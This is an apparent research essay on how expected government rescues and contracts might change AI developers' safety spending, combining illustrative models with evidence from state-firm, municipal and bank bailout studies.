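Suppose the company would earn $20 million if it invested and lose $10 million if it didn't, and its product is worth $100 million to society. If it doesn't invest and can bargain for a subsidy of half that value, it receives $50 million and ends up with $40 million, twice what it would earn by investing. Not investing is more profitable as long as the company can bargain for more than 30% of the product's value to society.

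Whether a developer is worth rescuing depends on its product's value to everyone who uses it, including private customers. A developer that sells almost nothing to the government could still be worth rescuing if hospitals and banks relied on its models, so the share of its revenue that comes from government is a poor measure of that value. Segal also finds that a price ceiling can soften the budget constraint, presumably because users gain more from a cheaper product and the company has less profit to lose by neglecting its costs.

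Competition among suppliers can remove the temptation to neglect costs and rely on a rescue. Suppose seven companies could each earn $20 million by investing, and the government needs only one of them. If all seven neglected their costs, each would have a one-in-seven chance of being the company the government subsidizes, which would leave it with $40 million. That chance is worth less than $6 million on average, so any of them would do better to invest. The Pentagon's seven AI suppliers might have this effect on one another, provided that the Pentagon could replace one with another.

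Whether an agency can afford to let a supplier fail depends on the cost of switching to another. The agency may have had seven suppliers to choose from when it signed, but after three years of building its systems around one of them, it has to retrain staff, rewrite software and repeat security checks before it can leave. If that would cost $40 million and the supplier needs $30 million to survive, the agency saves $10 million by paying for the rescue.

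The cost of switching to another developer limits what an agency will pay for a rescue. If agencies would lose $1 billion by switching and the developer needs $10 billion, switching costs alone can't justify a rescue. The agencies need the models and the staff who run them, and another company could buy the models in bankruptcy and hire the staff. A developer's owners therefore have less reason to expect a rescue than its users have to expect continued service.

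### What an expected rescue does to safety spending

All of these models concern wasted money. To see how a rescue might affect the chance of serious harm, take a simple model with invented numbers. A developer spends s billion dollars on safety. The probability of a disaster that would close it is

p(s) = 0.2e^(−s/2).

With no safety spending the probability is 20%, and each extra billion removes about two-fifths of whatever risk remains. V is the company's continuation value, meaning what its owners and managers expect to gain if it stays in business. The rescue probability r covers only a rescue after the disaster. The company chooses s to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

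s + p(s)(1 − r)V.

With a continuation value of $100 billion and no expectation of rescue, the company spends about $4.6 billion and the probability of disaster is 2%. Another $100 million would lower that probability by about 0.1 percentage points. Since the company has $100 billion to lose, this would save it about $100 million on average, which is what it costs. If the company expects a rescue half the time, the extra $100 million would save it only about $50 million, so it spends less.

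| Situation | Continuation value V | Rescue probability r | Amount at stake, (1 − r)V | Safety spending s | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No government contracts, no rescue | $100 billion | 0 | $100 billion | $4.6 billion | 2% |
| Even chance of rescue | $100 billion | 0.5 | $50 billion | $3.2 billion | 4% |
| Contracts double V, even chance of rescue | $200 billion | 0.5 | $100 billion | $4.6 billion | 2% |
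| Contracts double V but end after a disaster | $200 billion | 0 | $200 billion | $6.0 billion | 1% |

Government support can therefore make the company more or less careful, depending on whether it raises or lowers (1 − r)V, the amount the company expects to lose in a disaster. While that amount is above $10 billion, the company's best level of safety spending is s = 2 ln((1 − r)V/10). The probability of disaster is then 2 divided by the expected loss in billions, so halving the loss doubles the probability. If the expected loss is $10 billion or less, the company spends nothing on safety. A company worth $100 billion reaches that point when it is at least 90% sure of rescue.

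The two effects need not be similar in size. Contracts have to double the company's value to offset a 50% chance of rescue, and raise it by about 11% to offset a 10% chance. Public-sector sales bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. If they add about 1% to its continuation value, a 1% chance of rescue is enough to cancel the benefit. So the revenue itself can currently do little to make developers careful. A government relationship could still have a large effect in either direction if it changed what managers expect to happen after a disaster.

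Government contracts can also survive a disaster that drives away the company's other customers. Suppose half of the $200 billion comes from private customers, who would all leave, and half from agencies, which would all stay. The company then has $100 billion at stake and spends $4.6 billion, just as it would with no government contracts. The agencies could have made it more careful by being ready to leave too.

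### Rescues that make a company more careful

Economists developed the argument about continuation value for banks. In *Bank Bailouts*, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999; journal version Cordella and Levy Yeyati 2003) show that a central bank can reduce risk by committing in advance to rescue banks in certain circumstances, such as a shock to the whole economy. The promise raises the value of staying in business, and they find that this "value effect" outweighs the moral hazard. Economists have since tested which effect is larger, mainly on real banks.

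The safety model gives the same result if the government rescues a developer only from bad luck. Suppose the developer would be worth $200 billion if it were sure to survive the next financial slump, but it has an even chance of failing in the slump however well it behaves. Its continuation value is then $100 billion. If the government promises to rescue it in a slump but not after a disaster it causes, that value rises to $200 billion and the probability of disaster falls from 2% to 1%.

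A rescue from financial trouble and a rescue after serious harm can thus have opposite effects on safety. But a promise to cover financial losses also encourages the slow projects in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. A developer might test its models more thoroughly because it has more to lose, and still build data centers that nobody needs.

Officials would also have to tell bad luck from bad management, possibly within a few days. Maskin and Xu report a similar dispute over the traditional rule that central banks should lend only to banks that are short of cash but otherwise sound. The economist Charles Goodhart argued that in most cases nobody can tell in time whether a bank is sound. A developer whose model had caused a disaster during a market panic could plausibly blame the panic.

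Even early warning of failure can do harm. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Faure-Grimaud in which a company's share price predicts whether its main project will fail. The regulator can then step in before every failure, so the manager stops making an effort. Without the share price, the regulator would leave the project alone, because a manager who worked hard would probably succeed.

An expected rescue can also make a developer more careful if it protects the developer from other developers' failures. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) studies banks whose success depends partly on their own effort and partly on the stability of the whole system. A bank gains less from being prudent if it expects other banks' failures to ruin it anyway, so a rescue that shields it from those failures can make it more prudent. For AI, imagine a 40% chance that a rival's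 disaster leads to a ban that closes every developer. A company worth $100 billion then has an expected value of only $60 billion to protect through its own care, so it spends $3.6 billion on safety and accepts a 3.3% risk of causing a disaster itself. If the government promised to spare careful developers from the ban, the company would go back to spending $4.6 billion and accepting a 2% risk.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that this benefit is greater when banks gain little from the rescue itself. In the safety model so far, owners and managers keep everything after a rescue, but a state could save the company and replace both. If they kept only a fifth of their $100 billion, a 50% chance of rescue would reduce the amount at stake to $90 billion and raise the risk only from 2% to about 2.2%. If they kept nothing, even a certain rescue would leave the risk at 2%.

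### Harm, managers and rivals

The company in the model ignores harm to outsiders, which is a serious omission. Suppose a disaster would cost the company $100 billion and outsiders $900 billion. Anyone who counted the full $1 trillion would spend $9.2 billion on safety and accept a risk of 0.2%. The company accepts a risk of 2% even when it expects no rescue. If it expects a rescue half the time, it spends $1.4 billion less on safety, and the expected harm to outsiders rises by $18 billion. In this example, a hard budget constraint is far from enough to protect outsiders, but softening it harms them much more.

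Some managers may care about that harm for its own sake. If they count it as equivalent to a $100 billion loss of their own, an even chance of rescue raises the risk from 1% to 1.3%, a much smaller change than the doubling in the table. Other managers may not fear closure at all, because they are already rich or could join a rival the next day. They would also respond weakly to a rescue, and to the loss of a contract. In both cases the figures for the company as a whole overstate how much its budget constraint matters to the people who decide when a model is ready.

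Competition can make safety more expensive, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival. Suppose each billion dollars of safety spending also costs the developer a billion in lost sales. A company with $100 billion at stake would then spend $3.2 billion on safety and accept a 4% risk, the same as if it had an even chance of rescue. Government contracts could make this worse if agencies gave the largest ones to whoever released the most capable model first. Such contracts would increase the company's value, but also the sales it lost by delaying. If they doubled its value but tripled the sales it lost for each billion of safety spending, the risk would stay at 4%, and any larger loss of sales would push it higher. Developers would lose fewer sales by delaying if agencies bought on a fixed schedule from every supplier that passed a set of tests.

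Rivals can also make a rescue more likely by getting into trouble together. Maskin and Xu discuss Mitchell's idea that banks may become "too many to fail", since a government that could close one bad bank may not be able to close all of them. They also describe a model by Perotti in which even firms that could reform don't, because enough others are near insolvency to make a general rescue likely. If several AI developers borrowed to build data centers because of the same optimistic forecasts, each might reasonably think that its rivals' debts made a rescue more likely.

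### Gambling when close to failure

A company's continuation value falls as it gets closer to bankruptcy. In the safety model, with no hope of rescue, a developer worth $20 billion spends $1.4 billion on safety and accepts a 10% risk, while one worth $10 billion spends nothing on safety. Studies of safety-critical industries can show whether real companies take less care when they run short of money, but debt gives their owners a clear reason to gamble.

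Suppose a developer owes $120 billion. If it tests its next model properly, the company will certainly be worth $110 billion. If it rushes the release, there is a 30% chance that the company will be worth $200 billion and a 70% chance that it will be worth nothing. The rushed release is worse on average, at $60 billion. But after proper testing the lenders would take the whole $110 billion and the owners would get nothing, while a rushed release gives the owners a 30% chance of keeping $80 billion after repaying the debt, or $24 billion on average. Lenders would normally try to stop the rushed release, unless they expected the state to repay them.

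A government contract worth $40 billion could determine whether the company rushes its release. If rushing would lose the company the contract, careful testing is better for the owners. It brings the company's value to $150 billion and leaves them $30 billion, compared with an expected $24 billion from rushing. If the company keeps the contract either way, a successful rushed release leaves the owners $120 billion. A 30% chance of that is worth $36 billion, so they rush.

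## Evidence from state-backed enterprises

Those models use invented numbers, but economists have also measured what real organizations did when they expected the state to rescue them. Most of the evidence comes from socialist and formerly socialist countries, where rescues were common enough to study in large numbers.

### Hungarian firms that could hardly lose money

Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, analyzed the accounts of every state-owned firm in Hungary from 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in the last year). For each firm they calculated an "original" profit, roughly what it would have earned if the state had neither taxed nor subsidized it that year. They then put the taxes and subsidies back in stages.

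| Measure of profit, 1980 | Share of firms making a loss | Firms earning more than 30% of their assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original profit | 24.02% | 168 |
| Profit on the balance sheet | 2.32% | 68 |
| Profit after all taxes and subsidies | 0.18% | 8 |

Almost a quarter of the firms lost money before the state intervened, and only about three firms did afterwards. Taxes removed nearly all the very high profits. Subsidies came to 109% of the firms' combined original profit and taxes to 128%, so the state redistributed more than twice that profit in total.

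As a result, an industrial firm's performance had almost no bearing on how much money it kept. The correlation between firms' profitability before and after redistribution was 0.01, compared with 0.73 in state agriculture. Kornai and Matits suggest that state farms behaved more like the profit-seeking cooperatives and private plots around them.

Some accounts of the soft budget constraint include taxes on success. A manager who expects the state to take most of any extra profit has as little reason to cut costs as one who expects the state to cover a loss. AI developers face at most the second of these problems, because an ordinary profits tax leaves them most of their profit.

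Over five years, only 6.5% of firms shut down or merged into another firm, although more than 20% had persistently lost money before subsidies. The firms that disappeared were mostly more profitable than the survivors. In light industry in 1978, those about to disappear had an average original profitability of 21.5%, compared with 8.8% for the long-term survivors. Officials had closed or merged them for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. A state with enough control to rescue failing firms can also shut down successful ones, and President Trump's order against Anthropic's models was a mild version of this.

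Kornai and Matits also conclude that investment did not depend on profit. Their figures support this for original profit, meaning profit before redistribution, whose correlations with investment in later years are all close to zero. But the correlation reaches 0.30 for the profit that firms kept after redistribution, which is too high to attribute to chance with this many firms. Firms that kept more profit invested somewhat more, but the state had largely decided which firms those were.

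The study's main weakness is that the state also set many prices. If officials fixed the price of bread below its cost and paid the bakery the difference, for example, the bakery would show an original loss however well its managers ran it. Some of the losses that disappeared therefore came from price controls rather than poor management. Kornai and Matits accept that original profit doesn't measure efficiency, and say their figures support the theory but don't prove it. The accounts also don't record what managers expected, so Kornai and Matits had to infer this from how the state usually treated firms.

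The study found no sign in the figures up to 1980 that Hungary's market reforms of 1968 had hardened the budget constraint, or that the tougher financial discipline officials promised in the late 1970s had done so. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the reforms must have hardened it somewhat. A government's announcement that it will stop covering losses is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped.

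### Unpaid taxes and soft loans

After socialism ended, state support for firms became harder to see. Schaffer's *Government Subsidies to Enterprises in Central and Eastern Europe* found that open subsidies were fairly small and that little of the money went to manufacturers. Unpaid taxes were a bigger problem. In the Visegrád countries (Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia), firms owed back taxes worth 5% to 10% of national income and were running up new arrears of around 2% a year.

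Schaffer (1997), in *Do Firms in Transition Economies have Soft Budget Constraints?*, found that tax arrears had become the main source of soft budget constraints in the countries that reformed fastest, rather than credit between firms or bank lending, which economists had also blamed. Firms were usually strict with one another, and overdue bills between them were no larger than in Western economies. Hungarian banks held large amounts of bad debt in 1992, but by then they were already imposing hard constraints on their borrowers, so bad loans can be left over from an earlier period of soft lending.

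This is probably because a supplier can stop delivering and a bank can stop lending, but a tax office has nothing to withhold. It can only push the firm towards bankruptcy, which the rest of the government may not want.

*Enterprise Restructuring in Transition* (Djankov and Murrell, 2002), a survey of more than a hundred studies, found that the main channel of state support varied by country. In the mid-1990s, state-owned banks were the main channel in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia, and all five countries had significant or severe banking crises by the end of the decade. Romanian firms that kept losing money received about 50% more new bank credit, relative to their revenue, than firms that recovered. In Russia, local governments gave tax exemptions, while Kazakhstan and Lithuania relied more on direct subsidies.

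Most state support for enterprises in Poland and Hungary came in forms other than subsidies, so a count of subsidies alone would have missed it. Support for AI developers could be undercounted in the same way, because contracts and grants are the easiest kinds of public money to count. A government could also help a developer by failing to collect a tax bill, a fine or the interest on a loan, none of which would appear in a database of federal contracts.

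### Whether firms improved when support ended

Most of the studies that Djankov and Murrell surveyed estimate an equation of the form

Y = α + βX + γP + ε.

Y measures a firm's performance, such as its growth in sales or productivity. In studies of state support, P measures how hard the firm's budget constraint was. X covers the firm's other characteristics, and ε is what remains unexplained. Researchers want to know γ, the difference a harder constraint makes when the other characteristics stay the same.

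Djankov and Murrell combined 31 analyses of this kind and found that firms with harder budget constraints did better. Their combined test statistic was 8.4, and a value above about 2 would rarely arise by chance. The statistic fell to 6.8 when they gave more weight to studies that dealt better with the bias described below. For the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, the same weighting reduced the statistic from 4.2 to 2.3, so the evidence there is much weaker.

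These statistics measure confidence that the effect exists, and they can be high even when the effect is small. The partial correlation, which measures how closely hardness and performance moved together after allowing for other differences, was only 0.027 in Eastern Europe and 0.065 in the Commonwealth. Squaring these numbers shows that the budget constraint accounts for less than 0.1% and about 0.4% of the remaining differences in performance, respectively. Yet several of the underlying studies report large average effects. One estimated that soft financing lowered productivity growth by 2.7% in Eastern European firms, and another put the loss in labor productivity growth at 5.7% for Russian firms. Both kinds of result can be right, because an average difference of a few percent can explain very little of the variation among firms whose performance differs for many other reasons.

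The bias arises because weak firms attract rescues. Suppose that 20 firms out of 100 have bad managers and shrink by 5% a year, while the other 80 grow by 5%. The government rescues the 20, but this doesn't affect their growth. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the rescued firms grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly, and might blame the rescue. Djankov and Murrell acknowledge that none of the several remedies researchers have tried is entirely satisfactory.

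Comparisons can also make state firms look better run than they are. In a model by Guriev, private firms that fail sell their assets and disappear, while state firms that fail get more money and keep growing. The surviving state firms can then be larger and more profitable than the surviving private ones, even if their managers run them worse. Private firms also pay more for labor and capital, an extra cost Guriev calls a "bailout tax", because they compete for both with firms that expect a rescue.

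Both problems would be worse for AI. Researchers studying post-socialist economies had data on thousands of firms and could try to correct for these biases. There are too few frontier developers to tell statistically whether government support had made a company careless or had gone to one that was already careless.

Harder budget constraints also led firms to cut costs more than to restructure in other ways. In *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, Coricelli and Djankov studied more than 4,000 Romanian firms from 1992 to 1995 and found that harder constraints led them to cut jobs. In their model, a firm can cut costs on its own but needs outside finance to restructure more actively. Djankov and Murrell report a similar pattern in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, where harder constraints made firms more cost-efficient but didn't lead them to find new sources of revenue.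 An AI developer that lost state support would probably start by cutting costs too.

### Which managers expected help

Nearly all this research uses past support as a stand-in for expected support, a practice that Djankov and Murrell criticize. In their view, the study that comes closest to Kornai's definition is one that asked managers what support they expected.

*Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?* (Anderson, Korsun and Murrell, 2000) reports a 1996 survey of 249 large Mongolian firms, conducted after a mass privatization that had left the state with shares in 109 of them. Managers were asked to imagine that a sudden fall in revenue might force them to lay off workers, and to rate from 0 to 10 how much of the lost revenue the government would replace.

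| Firms | Expected no help | Average share of lost revenue that managers expected the state to replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All firms | 73.1% | 12.2% |
| No state shares | 80.7% | 7.5% |
| Minority state ownership | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| Majority state ownership | 57.7% | 24.1% |
| State shares held by the central government | 52.9% | 24.4% |
| State shares held by a local government | 72.4% | 13.3% |

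Even in majority state-owned firms, more than half of the managers expected no state aid. A minority state stake hardly raised expectations. The difference between central and local owners probably reflects how much each could afford, since Mongolia's local governments had tight budgets and no power to borrow. This fits Dewatripont and Maskin's point that a lender without spare cash can't soften a borrower's budget constraint.

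Anderson and colleagues tested whether the state had kept its shares in firms it would have rescued anyway. When they used statistical methods that allow for hidden differences between firms, the effect of central government ownership appeared stronger. By their estimates, as Djankov and Murrell report them, privatization reduced the share of firms with soft budget constraints from 78% to 23%.

A privately owned AI developer resembles the firms in the second row of the table, which suggests that its managers would expect little government help. But the privatization program left out airlines, railways, telecommunications and utilities, the companies a country finds hardest to do without, so their managers were not surveyed. If agencies and hospitals came to rely on a developer's models, the developer might have more in common with those companies.

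The wording of the question also limits what the answers mean. Anderson and colleagues blamed the imagined fall in revenue on "unfortunate market conditions" because they thought managers would not answer accurately if the question implied they were at fault. The survey therefore measures how far managers expect to be rescued from bad luck. To learn about safety spending, a researcher would also have to ask an AI developer's directors whether they would expect a rescue after a disaster caused by their own model.

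### Swedish municipalities and their debts

Swedish local governments provide evidence from a rich market economy. The central government made 1,408 discretionary transfers to them between 1979 and 1992. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) estimates that going from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised a municipality's debt by more than 20% on average, an increase equal to about 3.5% of total personal income in the area.

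The estimate relies on inferring the municipalities' expectations, because nobody had asked them. *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003), an earlier version of the research, covered 286 municipalities and 1,697 bailouts from 1974 to 1992. It assumed that local politicians judged their chances of a bailout from past bailouts of their own and neighboring municipalities. Based on a municipality's own history, being certain of a bailout raised its debt by 6% to 10% compared with having no chance of one. The effect based on neighbors' bailouts was roughly four times as large.

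Weak organizations are more likely to need rescuing, and this method partly addresses that problem by relating current debt to earlier bailouts. It still assumes that an earlier bailout affects borrowing only by changing expectations. That assumption could fail in a town with a shrinking population, which might need a bailout one year and a loan the next. Estimates based on neighbors' bailouts are less open to this objection, although a large factory closure can damage the finances of a whole district at once. Because the estimates differ, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

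If the result for neighbors is right, a rescue can change the behavior of organizations that receive nothing. The government would then have to count the extra risks that other AI developers took in response as one of the downsides of rescuing a developer. Rescuing a company that only builds data centers might affect developers less, because they would see it as less similar to themselves.

Attaching conditions to aid can reduce the harm to financial discipline. Dietrichson and Ellegård examined a later Swedish program that gave grants to 36 municipalities in financial trouble, provided that they first made efforts to improve their finances. Compared with similar municipalities outside the program, they showed no decline in financial discipline. The program gave municipalities reason to expect that help would come with conditions, and a government that wanted to support an AI developer without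 making it careless could try to create a similar expectation.

### Chinese AI companies and their police customers

Unlike the organizations discussed so far, China's facial-recognition companies made AI, and many of them sold to the police. A police contract can give a company access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) gathered information on these companies and their contracts with public security agencies. They estimated how much video came with each contract based on the agency's capacity to collect it.

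Companies that won data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies that won data-poor ones. This result comes from a triple-differences analysis, which compares changes over time so that lasting differences between companies don't distort the result.

Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports that companies with data-rich contracts almost immediately produced more for both government and commercial use, even though moving engineers onto a police project could have reduced what they produced for other customers. Yang suggests that the algorithms they developed for the police were also useful in commercial products.

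Both groups of companies had the police as a customer, so the comparison isolates the value of the data and doesn't test whether a company with a state contract felt safer than one without. Access to data is also an unusual kind of support for a failing company, because it doesn't pay wages or debts and a company doesn't get more of it by losing money. In the safety model, access to data would raise the continuation value without changing the rescue probability, which makes a company more careful if it would lose the data after a scandal.

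A state contract can thus be worth much more than the payment. This may be true of the Pentagon's small AI agreements of 2025, which also involve an exchange of data. The comparison may be weak, however, because language models learn mostly from text, whereas surveillance video was unusually close to what a facial-recognition company needed.

The Chinese state's reasons for buying more of this software are a better guide to whether it acts as a guarantor. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest led governments in China to buy more facial-recognition AI. These orders grew because the buyer needed the software, whereas under a soft budget constraint they would grow because the seller was in financial trouble. A company can't rely on protests happening when it runs short of money, and if the software helps prevent further unrest, governments may have less need to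 order more.

A state customer can even harden a company's budget constraint by paying late. Suppose a company spends $80 million a year providing software to cities that have agreed to pay $100 million a year, and the cities pay each bill two years late. The company will have spent $160 million before it receives anything, although its accounts show a profit of $20 million a year. If it can't borrow the money, it could fail despite having profitable contracts. Late payment is the opposite of tax arrears, because the company is in effect lending to the state. The cities are most likely to delay payment when their own revenue falls, which may be when private customers are cutting back too.

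Whether a higher level of government would then save the company is a separate question. Djankov and Murrell cite research showing that loss-making state-owned firms in China could always get credit, but a company that merely sells to the state can't assume the same treatment. They also report that giving local governments more control over budgets seems to have reduced rescues in China and Mongolia and increased them in Russia. For a company that depends on many separate police departments, state demand seems to be a valuable but changeable source of revenue rather than a guarantee.

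### How AI developers differ from state firms

A socialist firm and its bank had the same owner. Guriev points out that the Soviet state also owned any company that might have bought a failed firm's assets, so no private owners could lose their stakes and the state bore every loss. In the Soviet Union's last years, the government deficit rose from zero to 30% of national income. A frontier developer, by contrast, has shareholders and lenders who would normally lose money before the state did. They must also agree to each new round of funding, and may refuse while officials still hope the developer will recover.

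The Hungarian state could also repair a firm's finances by changing its prices. A government that buys 1% of a developer's output can't help the developer much this way. To add 10% to the developer's revenue, it would have to pay eleven times the going price, which auditors and rival suppliers would notice.

Some of the mechanisms don't depend on state ownership. In Guriev's model, an official who has approved a firm's investment keeps funding the firm despite knowing that it is failing, because closing it would mean admitting a mistake and one more attempt might work. A ministry official who had championed an AI developer could extend its contract for the same reason. Djankov and Murrell also found that larger state firms were more likely to receive soft financing, and frontier developers are very large.

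The most important difference for safety is that the researchers measured profits, productivity, jobs and debts, but not accidents. A study of 681 Chinese state firms by Li and Liang, described by Djankov and Murrell, shows why financial results can't be used to judge safety. The firms could have avoided 38% of their losses by dismissing all their "non-production" workers, a group that included cleaners and political counselors. By the same accounting, safety inspectors and researchers who check AI models for dangerous abilities are also non-production workers. Dismissing them would make a company look more efficient until an accident happened.

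## Evidence from bank guarantees and bailouts

The best measurements of how an expected rescue changes risk come from banks. There are thousands of banks, they report their loans in detail, and some have gained or lost a state guarantee while economists were collecting data. Economists can also price the guarantee.

### A guarantee as an option

Merton's *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977) treated a guarantee as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price whatever it is worth at the time. When a guaranteed bank fails, its owners in effect sell its assets to the guarantor for the full amount the bank owes. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that the cost of the guarantee can be calculated with the standard option-pricing formula and depends on how much the assets are worth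 and how much that value fluctuates.

A hypothetical bank will owe its depositors $90 million in a year. It can choose among three investments, each with an even chance of a good or a bad result.

| Investment | Good result | Bad result | Average value | Owners' average gain | Guarantor's average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | $110 million | $90 million | $100 million | $10 million | $0 |
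| Risky | $140 million | $60 million | $100 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| Risky and wasteful | $130 million | $50 million | $90 million | $20 million | $20 million |

The risky investment is worth no more than the safe one, but it earns the owners an extra $15 million on average, all of it from the guarantor. They would even choose the wasteful investment, which destroys $10 million, over the safe one.

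Without the guarantee, depositors who understood the risk would demand a higher repayment if the investment succeeded. To get $90 million on average from the risky investment, they would need $120 million after a good result. The owners would then get $10 million on average, the same as from the safe investment, so they would have no reason to gamble. For the wasteful investment, the depositors would need the whole $130 million.

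The owners in this example lose everything after a bad result, and the guarantor pays only the depositors. Wiping out shareholders in a rescue therefore doesn't remove the problem as long as the state protects lenders. The safety model used earlier has no lenders, which is why a rescue that was certain to happen didn't change the risk in that model when owners and managers kept nothing. A developer that built data centers with state-guaranteed loans would be more like the bank in the table.

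A guarantor could remove the temptation by charging $15 million for the risky investment and nothing for the safe one, but only if it knew which one the bank had chosen. Regular checks don't fully solve this problem. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, describe a model by Kanatas in which banks reduce their risk during examinations and raise it again between them.

### German banks and the chance of a rescue

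The option view predicts that protected banks will take more risk, but comparing rescued banks with others can't test this because, as with state firms, the weak are the ones rescued. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, avoided this problem by estimating the chance of rescue for every bank, including healthy ones. Their data covered all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. On average, about 8% were in distress each year, and most of those received new capital instead of being absorbed in a merger.

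Dam and Koetter first estimated how a troubled bank's chance of rescue depended on its finances and on regional conditions, including politics. For instance, rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states that had rescued many banks before. They then tested whether banks with a higher estimated chance of rescue were more likely to get into distress. Including political factors helps separate cause from effect, provided that an election affects a bank's risk only through its chance of rescue.

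The published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, reports that raising the expected chance of a rescue by two standard deviations increased the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In the 2011 draft, a change of that size was a rise from a 38% to an 89% chance of rescue. In the safety model, the same change would have a much larger effect, raising the probability of disaster for a company worth $100 billion from about 3% to 19%. Real banks may have reacted less because even careful banks sometimes fall into distress through bad luck, or because their managers had other reasons to avoid distress.

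Politicians might also press banks to lend more before an election, which would change risk directly and make the test unreliable. This is most likely at savings banks, which local governments own and whose boards often include local politicians. But the effect grew when Dam and Koetter left out the savings banks. They found no clear effect at banks organized as public companies, but there were too few of these to show that shareholders had kept them careful.

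Insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, rather than taxpayers, paid for these rescues. Alphabet's backing could affect Google's AI work in the same way.

Dam and Koetter also studied how the financial regulator treated banks it thought were at risk. Actions against managers, such as blocking appointments or limiting a manager's responsibilities, weakened the link between expected rescue and distress. Fines did so less reliably, and warnings made no difference. With other measures of risk, the result for managers disappeared, but the result for fines mostly held. To support a developer without making it careless, a government would probably have to threaten something the company or its managers would mind losing.

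Who carries out the rescue also matters. In Germany, either local politicians or a state-level association could rescue a troubled savings bank. *The political economy of bank bailouts* reports that politicians were 30% less likely to put in public money in the year before an election, although banks got into trouble just as often. The banks that politicians rescued restructured less and performed considerably worse than those the association supported.

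### Savings banks that lost their guarantee

German savings banks had an explicit state guarantee until 2001 and could not legally become insolvent. Commercial banks complained of unfair competition, and in July 2001, after a lawsuit, the European Union had Germany phase the guarantees out. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) studied 452 savings banks and their business borrowers before and after the decision. The change is useful for research because it resulted from a dispute about subsidies, and there was no banking crisis at the time that could have made the banks cautious anyway.

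The savings banks became more careful. The average borrower scored 7.7% higher on a measure of financial health calculated from its accounts. Loans were 17.5% smaller, and borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest despite being safer. The banks dropped some risky customers and became stricter with new ones. Borrower quality rose most at the banks that had lent to the weakest borrowers while the guarantee was in place.

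The banks made much of this change in their lending while the state still guaranteed most of their debts. Until July 2005, it even covered most new debts, as long as they came due by the end of 2015. The timing fits Kornai's view that a soft budget constraint is an expectation.

Investors also demanded more interest from the savings banks, whose bond yields rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points above those of government bonds around the decision. The gap hardly changed for other German banks. The savings banks then relied more on insured deposits and less on lenders who would charge for risk. Losing a guarantee can thus lead a borrower to seek money from people who still have no need to monitor it.

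A recession in 2002 and 2003 could also have made the banks cautious, but a comparison group of 877 other German banks became riskier over the same years. New rules for the savings banks' shared rescue fund can't explain the whole change either, because officials announced them in late 2003, after lending had become safer. That fund continued to support troubled savings banks, so the study measures the effect of losing only one layer of protection. A complete end to rescues might have had a larger effect.

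### American banks approved for crisis money

In October 2008 the US government offered to buy shares in banks to stop the financial crisis from spreading, and it eventually invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions. Of the 521 publicly traded institutions that Duchin and Sosyura studied, 416 applied. Regulators approved 329 and turned down the rest. The sample leaves out the 17 largest institutions, which regulators treated differently.

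The table shows how the approved banks changed compared with similar banks that regulators had refused.

| Measure | Change at approved banks relative to refused banks |
| --- | --- |
| Capital relative to assets | 13.6% higher |
| Average interest charged on loans | 23.1% higher |
| Riskier securities, within investments | 6.8% higher |
| Safer securities, within investments | 11.2% lower |
| Estimated risk of default | 21.4% higher |

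The approved banks looked safer by the ratio that regulators watched most closely, because the government had given them capital. But they moved into riskier loans and securities within the same official categories, which the ratio didn't reflect. An AI developer under a government contract could similarly do well on the tests in the contract while spending less on precautions that the tests didn't cover.

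Fifty-one of the approved banks never took the bailout money, and Duchin and Sosyura found a similar increase in risk among such banks, so the capital itself can't be the main cause. They think banks and their investors took approval as a sign that the government would probably save the bank next time too. If they are right, a government could make an AI developer less careful simply by announcing that the country can't do without the company.

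However, regulators tended to refuse the weakest banks, and a weak bank that has lost hope of help may cut its lending for that reason alone. Part of the gap probably comes from refused banks becoming more cautious, since the share of risky mortgages in their new lending fell. Duchin and Sosyura tried to account for how regulators chose banks by matching similar banks and by using differences in approval that came from banks' connections to members of Congress on the finance committees. The results were similar, but no such method can rule out the effect of everything regulators knew about the applicants.

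The pattern seems to extend beyond one crisis. Esade's *Risky business* describes research by Del Viva and colleagues on bailouts from 1980 to 2014, which suggests that rescues led banks to take more risk. The researchers found that bank shares could come to resemble lottery tickets, as the option view predicts when someone else covers the losses.

### Unprotected rivals

A guarantee can also affect banks that don't have one. Hakenes and Schnabel's *Banks without Parachutes* argues that a protected bank expands and competes harder for deposits, which cuts its rivals' profit margins. The rivals then have less to lose by failing, so they take more risk.

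Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested this on more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich and middle-income countries in 2003. They estimated each bank's chance of rescue partly from the agency Fitch's ratings of how likely outside support was. They then calculated the market share of each bank's protected rivals, weighting each rival's share by its chance of rescue. If one rival had 30% of the country's banking assets and was certain to be rescued, and another had 20% and a 50% chance of rescue, the total would be 40%.

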